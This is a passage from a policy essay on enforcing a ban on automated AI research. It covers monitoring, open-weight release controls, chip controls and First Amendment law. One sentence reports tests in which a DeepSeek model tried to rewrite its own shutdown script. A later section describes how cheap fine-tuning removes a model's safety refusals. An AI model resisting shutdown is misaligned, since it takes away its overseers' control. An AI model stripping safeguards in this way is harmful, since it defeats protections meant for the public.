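This problem would get worse if the law deterred violators. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its former level. If penalties reduced the number of forbidden projects from 100 to 10, the test would still wrongly flag about 1,000 innocent clusters, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The example also assumes that the authorities have a complete list of clusters. If they knew about only half of them, they could expect to catch at most about half of the violators, even with a perfect test.

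### Open and secret rule-breakers

People who break the ban openly are much easier to find. Scher expects some would publish their results for ideological reasons or organise events. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and he thinks an AI agency could do the same. A paper or code repository describes the research and often names the people who did it, so investigators would not need to find a cluster first.

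Open-source AI research depends on publicity. Contestants in the nanoGPT speedrun have to share their code so that others can check their records, and collectives recruit volunteers by showing what they have achieved. An official who followed a few dozen websites and chat servers could learn about much of this work within days. Some contributors use pseudonyms, so the official might know what they had done without knowing who they were.

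But watching publications cannot stop a discovery from spreading. By the time an official reads a paper, others may have copied its method, including a large developer in a country that has not adopted the ban. When researchers break the ban openly, detecting the violation is easier than identifying and punishing them soon enough to discourage the next group.

Secret groups are much harder to find, but secrecy also limits what they can achieve. They cannot ask strangers to test their ideas or rely on a company to try a method they have never published. The Muon optimizer was used to train very large models because its inventors shared it publicly. A group that kept such a method secret could use it only on its own few chips, unless it found a partner with more, who might then report it. A better harness is the exception, because the group could use it at once without publicity or a partner.

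### Privacy and misuse

The methods that would reveal the most about small groups are also among the most intrusive. The customer checks proposed in 2024 already required more than a name and address. Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* lists payment details, customers' IP addresses, and the date and time of each access among the information that providers would have to collect. These records would show who had rented chips and when, but to learn why, investigators would need to examine customers' code or their conversations with AI models. Those contain trade secrets, medical information and much else unrelated to AI research.

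Scher concedes that bad actors could misuse some of his mechanisms for political repression, to suppress legitimate research or to extend surveillance too far. Monitoring set up to find forbidden experiments could also reveal a journalist's sources or a dissident's plans. Well-meaning officials could also do harm by implementing the rules badly. He considers whistleblower programmes minimally invasive but thinks other mechanisms would need extremely careful safeguards. As one safeguard, he suggests using software to review code and documents and report to inspectors only whether it has found a possible violation. This would keep inspectors from seeing most private material, but its owners would have to trust software they could not inspect.

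Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, likewise accept that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave a handful of people in one company in control of superintelligence. They set the limit at 16 H100s partly to leave hobbyists alone, since 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own that many. But they also estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. To keep pace, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after the second. If research continued at that rate, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous too. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they consider it morally undesirable to try.

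## Restricting the release of model weights and research software

The sceptics' fourth premise, that nobody can recall released models and software, is true of everything published so far. But small groups also depend on future releases, which a few well-funded companies, most of them Chinese, control. Restricting those companies' releases would leave small groups with the models they already have, which would gradually fall behind.

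### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are files, and every download is a complete working copy. At one terabyte, the weights of a top open model take about 22 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second. The model can then run without an internet connection. Deleting the publisher's original page affects only people who have not yet downloaded the files.

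A government could order everyone to delete their copies of a model's weights but could not check that they had done so, since anyone can show an inspector an empty disk and hide another copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem even for a model that has never left its developer. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips, and developers save many intermediate versions. If only a limited group has the weights, he thinks the authorities might still stop them from spreading further, though it would be very hard to confirm this.

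Enforcers might not have long to stop model weights from spreading. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later someone posted the weights online as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but a torrent has no central server that anyone can shut down.

### From restricting training to restricting inference

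The plan Barnett discusses would restrict training but let people keep running existing models, because he does not regard those as catastrophically dangerous. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could substantially help to develop a model that could, or if somebody could modify it to do either. An open-weight model able to automate AI research would therefore qualify even if it could do no direct harm.

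After the release of such a model, governments would have to restrict inference as well as training, since its users could look for better methods without training anything large. Barnett describes two ways to restrict inference: monitoring chips for forbidden work, such as AI research, or verifying that they run only approved models. Either would have to cover every cluster big enough to hold the model.

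Authorities would have to search for far more clusters to stop people running a released model than to stop them training one. Suppose they could not account for a million AI chips, about the number Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain after further tracing. Those chips could form at most 100 clusters of 10,000, the low end of Barnett's estimate for training a frontier model, but they could form 62,500 clusters of 16, which is enough to run a one-terabyte model. Barnett therefore considers such a release almost impossible to reverse. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect as publishing them.

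Today's open-weight models do not seem to have reached this point, since even the best closed models are still poor at inventing methods. Closed models will probably reach it first. If open models continue to trail them by a few months, governments would have that long to stop developers from publishing an equally capable open model, provided they already had the legal power.

### Where small actors get their models

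Small groups seldom have the chips to train the strongest models they use. The open-weight models in Prime Intellect's speedrun results came from three Chinese companies: Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) names the same three as the cheaper, downloadable competition to OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek alone reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026).

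Other suppliers include OpenAI and the student-led team that built a 35-billion-weight model for AI research. A rule aimed at the largest releases would miss models of that size. Still, half a dozen companies probably determine how good the best freely available model will be next year. Catherine Thorbecke warns in a Straits Times column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), that losing the Chinese models could be devastating for the start-ups and research institutions around the world that rely on them.

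Under a rule on new releases, Kimi K3's users could still fine-tune it and connect it to better harnesses. METR's pilot experiment suggests that a group limited to this year's models would get less done in a day, but it could keep working.

### What American controls have done to release schedules

Two American measures against Chinese developers provide a partial test, although they are meant to slow rivals rather than to keep weights private. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making it harder for other developers to distil their models, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The US rule of 19 November 2026 covers Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

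The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One of these people attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects that to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

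If a company releases a model every six months, its newest one is three months old on average, compared with six months old if it releases one every twelve months. Small groups that relied on Moonshot would therefore work with models about three months older than they do now. That delay is modest and depends on a complete loss of access, which has not happened.

On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.AI says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with two to three trillion. At half a byte per weight, 750 billion weights take up 375 gigabytes, so anyone who had them could run the model on a single server of eight H100s. Kimi K3 needs three such servers. If a shortage of chips leads developers to build smaller models, the shortage may both delay the next release and make that release cheaper for a small group to run.

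### Whether governments have restricted releases

Beijing has come closer than Washington to controlling what its companies publish. In July 2026 Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Policy analysts warned that month that regulation might soon change, as models such as GLM-5.2 closed the gap with the frontier (Shen, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, 2026). Yet President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai the same month that countries must "encourage open source". Webster notes that Xi turned next to security and control, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

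On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce issued draft rules, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), that would add 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of them and identify the recipient, the destination country and the expected value of the deal. These requirements fit a sale to a known buyer better than the release of a file that anyone can download for free.

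The draft treats open releases leniently. The ministry said that companies making AI technology open source would get automatic licences, in effect letting them export as soon as they filed the paperwork. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The controls also exclude access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could publish their models, but said the rules would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data". Z.AI's GLM-5.3 became available to download that month, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

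China has thus set up a licensing system for releases that, for now, lets nearly everything through. Thorbecke interprets the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could cut off the supply. If so, it could later limit automatic licences to weaker models without designing a new system. Such a restriction might have little to do with recursive self-improvement, since the ministry emphasised cyberattacks and officials also want to protect China's technological position, but small actors abroad would still lose access to the stronger models.

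The United States has not gone as far. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew the rule that May. An American law could bind Meta and OpenAI but could not stop Moonshot from publishing in China, so restricting the leading open-weight models would require the Chinese government's cooperation.

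### Testing models before release

DeepSeek's own release policy, published on 3 December 2026, is an example of what a government might require. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that loss of control includes self-improvement. For each risk, the company compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models.

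| Tier | Capability in a given area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of critical risks, measures to reduce them, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence that the model stays safely below the critical level |

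Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters used on its website, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. The research organisation Concordia AI found that one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without a provider's filters and 12% with them.

The policy's first tier has no fixed capability limit. If Moonshot published a model that could automate AI research, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one under standard procedures. This makes some sense for a single company, since its release would add little to what people could already download. But across the industry, the least cautious publisher sets the standard for everyone else. A government could avoid this by setting an absolute limit, but it would then have to decide how much research ability to allow.

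DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analyses. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company's committee has at least seven members from management, product, safety and other teams. The committee can invite outside experts, but DeepSeek is still judging its own product. Compulsory tests by an independent body would be more credible and need not cost much. Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method used about $9,000 of computing per model, at $3 per GPU-hour.

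A test before release can also underestimate what a model will do later. Kimi K3 did better in the speedrun with Prime Agent than with Moonshot's own harness, and Cognition improved it by training it further. Testers would have to allow for such improvements, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released.

### Models that refuse to help, or do not know how

Developers could instead publish capable models trained to refuse to do AI research. This training is easy to add but also easy to undo. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), a critique of restrictions on open-weight models, cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples broke a model's safety training and cost less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute also found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough. Fine-tuning only has to remove the refusals, because the model's research skill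 is still in the weights. Someone who can set up a research agent could probably do this too.

A more durable approach would be to leave the skill out altogether by removing machine-learning papers and code from the training data, so that a user would have to teach the model the subject. This seems more promising for biological weapons, which depend on specialised knowledge, than for AI research, which draws heavily on ordinary programming, statistics and the ability to carry out a long task. Most customers would have little use for a model without those skills, and a model that had them could read whatever machine-learning papers its user supplied.

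### Hosting platforms

Most people find open-weight models through a few websites, so a government could order those sites to remove banned models. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. Many were modified versions of other people's models. A site can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Moderators would then have to rely on the model's name, its structure or tests of its behaviour, and two million models are far too many to test thoroughly.

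Removing a banned model from hosting sites would still make it harder to find, particularly for a student who would not look for a torrent. It could also hinder collectives, which use these sites to share improved versions and recruit volunteers. But people who already had the files could pass them on privately, and a Chinese hosting site would not have to obey an American order. Platforms could do more by refusing to host a new model until it had passed a test, although that works only if the developer does not publish it elsewhere.

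### Chips that run only approved models

Hardware controls could in principle restrict the use of models that are already public. A chip might contain a secure module that calculated the fingerprint of any model loaded into it and blocked those not on an approved list. The chip would not need a constant internet connection. Gomes describes operating licences that a chip can check offline, under which the chip slows down or stops if its licence expires without being renewed.

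Such a rule would interfere with much legitimate work. Karpathy's autoresearch trains about 100 new models a night, and none of them would be on an approved list. The rule could exempt small models and require approval only for those large enough to act as capable research agents. The experiments could then run, but the agent directing them could not run on the same chips. A start-up that fine-tuned a large model for its customers would still need approval for each new version.

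The bigger difficulty is that the millions of AI chips already in use were not built for this. Gomes expects them to operate for years with few or no such guarantees. Barnett says monitoring mechanisms must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. Most existing secure computing environments run on general-purpose processors, and in tests Gomes cites, GPUs ran DeepSeek models about 12 times as fast as those processors. Manufacturers would also have to cooperate, and customers abroad may not want chips that another government can switch off. Gomes suggests requiring several parties to authorise any shutdown, to prevent abuse.

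Even Gomes, who favours hardware controls, would start with much more limited ones. The chips would keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered installations, and report at regular intervals. The record-keeping rule would not affect an experiment on eight chips. Tying models to registered installations might stop a small group from running an unregistered copy of a frontier model, but only on new hardware.

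Barnett recommends restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres, a simpler measure that would help sooner. The buyers would still have access to chips, and a cloud company could check what they were running if the law required it.

### Research-agent software

Software for research agents is even harder to control than weights, because people can write their own version as well as copy an existing one. A competent programmer who had read a description of autoresearch could write something similar in a day or so. An open-weight model could write much of it on request, as Prime Agent's rewrite of its own code suggests.

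A ban on such software would also be hard to confine to AI research. A research agent needs the same functions as the coding agents that programmers use every day, and a user can turn a coding agent into a research agent by changing its instructions. A rule that covered all coding agents would affect far more people than those doing the research it was meant to stop.

The difference between Kimi K3's two speedrun results shows that a good harness has some value, so asking companies to keep their best harnesses private might slow small groups a little. However, small groups can write their own harnesses but cannot train a model like Kimi K3, so restricting weights would hold them back far more than restricting software.

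### The case against restricting releases

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models tends to move risk somewhere less visible instead of reducing it. People who lose a legal source turn to informal copies, foreign cloud companies or providers outside Western regulation. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools.

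Restricting releases also raises a question of fairness between countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 have regions that offer GPUs. Elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only way to use advanced AI without sending data to a foreign company. Restrictions would leave these countries more dependent on the United States and China, whose companies would keep the strongest models for themselves.

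Gomes compares open-weight models to encryption software. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, because anyone could copy the code. Controls on physical goods have worked better, so Gomes would regulate chips instead of files. Restricting downloads also wouldn't prevent the cheap fine-tuning attack, which worked on a closed model through its developer's own service.

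These are good arguments against trying to suppress models that are already public. They are weaker against a rule on future releases, because people can turn to another source only if one exists. Smugglers can move existing chips, and employees can use a forbidden chatbot that is already online, but neither can get the weights of a model its developer has kept private unless somebody steals them. The comparison with encryption also fails, because a few programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics, whereas a frontier model takes thousands of chips to train. This reply will weaken as training costs fall, and it would weaken immediately if the rule left out one major publisher.

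The developer of a closed model can also watch for attempts to remove its safeguards and cut off customers who try, but nobody can cut off someone who has downloaded the weights. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially where a model has extreme capabilities, and expects more users to stay within the law if they have a monitored and affordable alternative. Hosted versions of the strongest models could be that alternative for a university group with a modest budget. They would be less useful to a ministry that cannot send its citizens' records abroad, and its country would still depend on a foreign company's decision to keep the service running.

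## Free speech, academic freedom and the wording of criminal bans

The sceptics' fifth premise, that law and the threat of punishment will not stop the remaining researchers, raises the question of what the law could punish. The US Congress could probably ban automated AI experiments, even on one chip. It would have much more trouble stopping researchers from publishing what they learned, and the courts have not settled whether sharing model weights counts as speech. The wording of the current bill is a separate weakness, because judges can strike down a criminal law that is too unclear to follow.

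### Running, publishing and sharing

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict speech only incidentally, and the government then needs to show only a substantial connection to an important interest. Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone has heard it. They apply none of these tests to laws that affect only conduct.

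Most judges would probably treat a ban on running research agents like existing licensing rules for work with dangerous pathogens and radioactive material, because a student who leaves an agent running overnight isn't communicating with anyone. The student's lawyer could reply that the Supreme Court, in Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), counted creating information as speech, along with spreading it. This reply is stronger if the government bans an experiment because of what people might learn from it. MIRI's Article VIII comes close to doing this, since it defines much of its Restricted Research by whether the work would produce better methods. A ban on unsupervised machine research, regardless of its findings, would be easier to defend.

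Publishing a method is speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the First Amendment to protect AI research in universities, and probably in companies too, though perhaps less strongly. They conclude that a scheme for classifying AI research would lead to prior restraints, which courts presume unconstitutional. Scher helped draft MIRI's treaty, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

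The table gives the likely position for each activity.

| Activity | Example | Test a US court would probably apply | Prospects for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | A student's overnight agent | None, or intermediate scrutiny | Good |
| Publishing a method | A paper on a new optimizer | Strict scrutiny, or the still harsher test for prior restraints | Poor |
| Sharing readable code | A volunteer's harness | Intermediate scrutiny, if the law targets what the code does | Uncertain |
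| Sharing weights | A start-up's fine-tuned model | Intermediate scrutiny, or none if weights are not speech | Fair |

### The encryption cases

The closest precedents concern encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. In the early 1990s the State Department controlled exports of encryption software as munitions, because it feared that foreign governments and terrorists would use the software to hide messages from American intelligence.

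Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a string of fixed length. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, and Snuffle illustrated his point by turning a hash function into an encryption system in fewer than four pages of code. When he asked whether he could publish it, officials told him he needed a licence for the program, a plain-English version of it and the academic paper describing it. They withdrew the claim about the paper after he sued in February 1995.

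Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. That December she struck down the State Department's export licensing rules. The Commerce Department had taken over licensing by then, and she struck down its rules in August 1997, though the government could keep enforcing them during its appeal. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision that May by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials had no deadline after referring an application to the President, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The majority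 held that this was an unlawful prior restraint, but emphasised that its ruling was narrow and that much software "surely is not" expressive.

The ruling lasted less than five months. In September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Before the rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules to let people post open-source encryption code without a licence if they told the government where to find it. Bernstein thought the new rules were still too burdensome and continued his lawsuit. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer told the court that officials would not enforce several parts of the rules, according to Bernstein's press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). Patel ruled against him in 2003 because he lacked standing to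 sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of them fell under the export rules. He could export a chapter of his textbook on paper, but he would need a licence to export an electronic copy containing the same kind of code. In April 2000 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges said courts should also consider what the code does, and that the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural". Because the rules had just changed, they sent the case back without deciding whether the restrictions were lawful.

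### Whether AI code and weights are speech

Junger's case is still binding precedent in the four states of the Sixth Circuit, but Bernstein's has no such force anywhere. Both men wanted to publish code and were already free to encrypt files at home, so neither case would help a student who wanted to run a research agent.

A volunteer who maintains a harness has a better free speech claim, since programmers read and criticise harnesses much as cryptographers read Snuffle. The American Association of University Professors argued in Junger's case that code is most clearly protected when scholars use it to communicate. That argument would favour a university group over a start-up selling a product.

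Later courts have often upheld restrictions on code because of what it does. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a federal appeals court in New York agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order forbidding a hacker magazine to post it. Mark and Scher also cite the prosecution of an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software, and restrictions on code for making untraceable "ghost guns". A ban on research harnesses might survive on similar grounds, but the government would have to explain why it needed to suppress software so similar to an ordinary coding agent.

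Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write algorithms as readable text and teach them in graduate courses, whereas nobody discusses a trillion weights one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, and write that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect it. The majority expressed "no opinion" on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any, so the precedent is weaker than they suggest.

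A university group could argue that its model's weights are a research result, which others need in order to check its findings. The government could borrow an argument from the dissenting judge in Bernstein's case, who pointed out that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it and have no interest in its ideas. The same is surely true of most people who download a language model. As of September 2025, when Mark and Scher wrote, the Supreme Court had never ruled on whether software is speech.

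### The hydrogen bomb article

The government would have to meet a standard it has almost never met to block a research paper before publication. In 1971 it tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled against it. Justice Potter Stewart sided with the newspaper because he could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

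In 1979, the government stopped a magazine from publishing an article for six months. The article, written by Howard Morland for *The Progressive*, explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out has never had any connection to the government. Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that the government did not have to show that an official had classified the information or that anyone had leaked it. It had to show only that the information fit the Act's definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the Act requires. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication with a temporary order on 9 March and later an injunction (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979).

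In September another local newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed a letter that revealed similar information. The government abandoned its case the next day, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979). The Progressive published the article that November (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*).

Because the government dropped the case, no higher court ruled on whether information can be secret from its creation. Prosecutors have rarely brought similar cases since. A public trial may force them to reveal more secrets, so they often settle for administrative penalties or bring charges under other laws. In 2008, for example, they charged Ben-Ami Kadish, who had passed nuclear documents to Israel, with espionage rather than a violation of the Atomic Energy Act.

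A similar secrecy law for AI would be harder to defend. To block a paper on a better optimizer, the government would have to prove that the paper would cause immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but experts still disagree about how likely runaway self-improvement is. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic would help to show that AI speeds up AI research, but would not connect one paper to a catastrophe. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. The law would also make discoveries secret as soon as they were made, so a student whose agent found a better training method overnight might commit a crime by telling their supervisor.

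MIRI's treaty would not solve this problem, because the Supreme Court held in Reid v. Covert in 1957 that a treaty cannot override the Constitution. The government could bind its own agencies, but could not easily promise that private researchers would keep quiet. The government can already put secrecy orders on patent applications, and has done so hundreds of times for cryptography, according to If Anyone Builds It. Those orders would miss most code posted online, because few people who post their code apply for a patent first.

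### Published research under today's export rules

American export rules now exempt most public research. Exporters generally need no licence for technology or software that anyone can obtain without restriction, including anything posted on a public website. The rules also exclude fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule likewise exempted published model weights.

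But officials can narrow this exemption. A 2020 rule still controls gun-making files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool, even after someone has posted them online. Model weights are also ready for a machine to use, so the Commerce Department could try to write a similar exception for models that can automate research. Uploading such a model to a public site would then count as an export, as posting Snuffle did, and would probably lead to similar lawsuits.

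### A trait that "could lead to" superintelligence

Even a ban that left speech alone would have to make clear what it forbids. The Constitution's guarantee of due process makes a criminal law void if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can apply it as they please. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is at risk because it forbids systems with a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and nobody knows what leads to superintelligence because nobody has built it. The Act is in less danger from Schlangen's objection in Reason that it would ban systems for what they could do instead of any harm they have done. Laws against drunk driving and possessing explosives do much the same, so this is hardly a constitutional defect in itself.

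In Johnson v. United States in 2015, the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and estimate its risk, and after several attempts of its own, the Court concluded that they could not do this consistently. The phrase "could lead to" might require even more guesswork. But the Court said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

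The government would therefore rely on the Act's six listed traits. If the list is complete, a jury would only have to decide whether the defendant's system had one of them, such as the capacity to automate AI research, and experts could test for that. If the six are only examples, almost any useful trait might qualify. A court that wanted to uphold the Act would read the list as complete.

The definition of superintelligence has a similar weakness. Sanders and Casar include any system that "can easily be modified" to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A developer who publishes weights would have to guess how easily strangers could improve them, and the answer might change when someone builds a better harness.

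The Supreme Court has accepted less precise wording in a law when prosecutors must also prove a guilty state of mind. The Act requires at least recklessness, so someone who had no idea that a downloaded model could do research would be innocent. This requirement helps less when the disagreement is about what the law means. A researcher might know what a model can do and honestly believe that "automate" means working without people. Prosecutors could cite the broader reading in the sponsors' press release, which is not part of the law.

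A vagueness defense would probably protect small actors more than large ones, because courts are reluctant to hear it from someone whose conduct the law plainly covers. Anthropic, which publishes estimates of how much of its research Claude leads, is close to being plainly covered. The law applies much less clearly to a student whose agent tunes a small model. A court might therefore apply the Act to Anthropic and throw out the student's conviction, unless it struck the provision down for everyone, as in Johnson.

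### Licences, grants and chips

Drafters can avoid many of these problems by regulating something other than speech. Mark and Scher think the government could require a licence to release a model, even if courts treat the release as speech. The scheme would need clear criteria, quick decisions and court review, all of which the encryption rules lacked. The government would also have to justify each refusal.

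Mark and Scher also rely on Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project. In that 2010 case, the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either planned an imminent attack. The comparison with open models is imperfect because the project wanted to help those particular groups, whereas someone who publishes weights offers them to everybody. Still, the case suggests that judges will accept predictions in national security cases that they might reject in others.

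Only Congress could create such a scheme. Courts now require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has this for licensing models or classifying AI research. A new agency would also be slow to make rules. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and a final review can take 90 more. Together these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer comments. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months, a rule prompted by a new closed model could arrive well after its open equivalent. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from some of these steps. This would speed up rulemaking but give university groups and volunteers less chance to point out that a definition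 covered them by mistake.

Universities depend heavily on public money, so grant conditions may work better there than prosecutions. Congress could refuse to fund automated AI research, as the government did with some virus experiments in 2014, and could ban it on publicly funded clusters. But the Supreme Court held in 2013, in a case about AIDS charities, that the government cannot use a grant to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. Grant conditions also would not affect an online collective that pays for its own chips.

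Mark and Scher say the First Amendment does not cover hardware at all, so rules on chips raise the fewest speech problems. Congress could require owners to register clusters, or cloud companies to identify customers, regardless of what the chips were used for. But if the rules exempted small clusters, as the treaty does, the government could restrict the student only by banning the activity itself.

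The narrower offence of running a research agent without human approval of each experiment would be the most likely to survive a court challenge, provided that prosecutors had to prove the defendant acted knowingly and that the ban did not cover papers or code. But someone who broke the law in private could publish the resulting method as their own idea, and the First Amendment would make it very hard to stop the paper.

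### Europe and China

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly protects scientific research as well as speech, so a European student could invoke it to defend the experiment itself. Governments may limit these rights if the limits are necessary and proportionate, so a court would have to weigh the burden on the student against the ban's benefits. The less an eight-chip experiment matters, the harder the ban is to justify. European judges examine prior restraints closely but, unlike American judges, do not presume them unlawful, so a government might find it easier to stop a dangerous paper in Europe. The EU's AI Act currently exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and a ban on automated AI research would have to change that exemption.

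China's constitution also promises freedom of speech and of scientific research, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating it, so a researcher would have almost no way to challenge even a vague ban. Officials can also declare information a state secret and punish anyone who reveals it. If the Chinese government wanted to stop its researchers from publishing a training method, it would not face the main legal obstacle that exists in the United States. However, a broad ban on publication would conflict with Xi's public support for open source.

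## Whether researchers would obey

The fifth premise also includes a prediction that some researchers will carry on regardless of the legal penalties. A few surely would, but a few dozen holdouts matter much less than several thousand. Past restrictions on biology suggest that university scientists mostly comply unless they stand to gain a lot of money or fame.

### Reasons to comply

Most people obey most laws even when the police are unlikely to catch them. Many think they ought to, and others would hate to explain an arrest to their family. Researchers have further reasons to obey. A professor could lose their salary, grants and students, and a student who spent three years on illegal experiments could not put them in a thesis. A start-up would have to hide its main business from its bank and its investors. A hobbyist who rents a chip at weekends doesn't need approval from a university,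 bank or investor, but could still lose their job if convicted.

Nobody has measured how many researchers would stop, but there are two published guesses. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its former level as researchers quit and investors withdraw. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess in *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that a legal ban on publishing new algorithms would stop about 99.9% of people and almost every company, and they would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Neither guess rests on data, and all three men work at MIRI, which wants such a ban.

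Scher's figure is weak evidence of how small groups would behave. If large developers do 95% of frontier research and all of them stop, total effort falls to 5% of its current level, well within his range, even if every student and volunteer carries on.

The guess that 99.9% would obey does concern individuals, but the remaining 0.1% could still be many people. It would be 70 of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, or 8,000 of Hugging Face's 8 million users in 2025, though few of those 8,000 could invent a useful algorithm. The guess also assumes a ban on publishing, which American courts would probably strike down.

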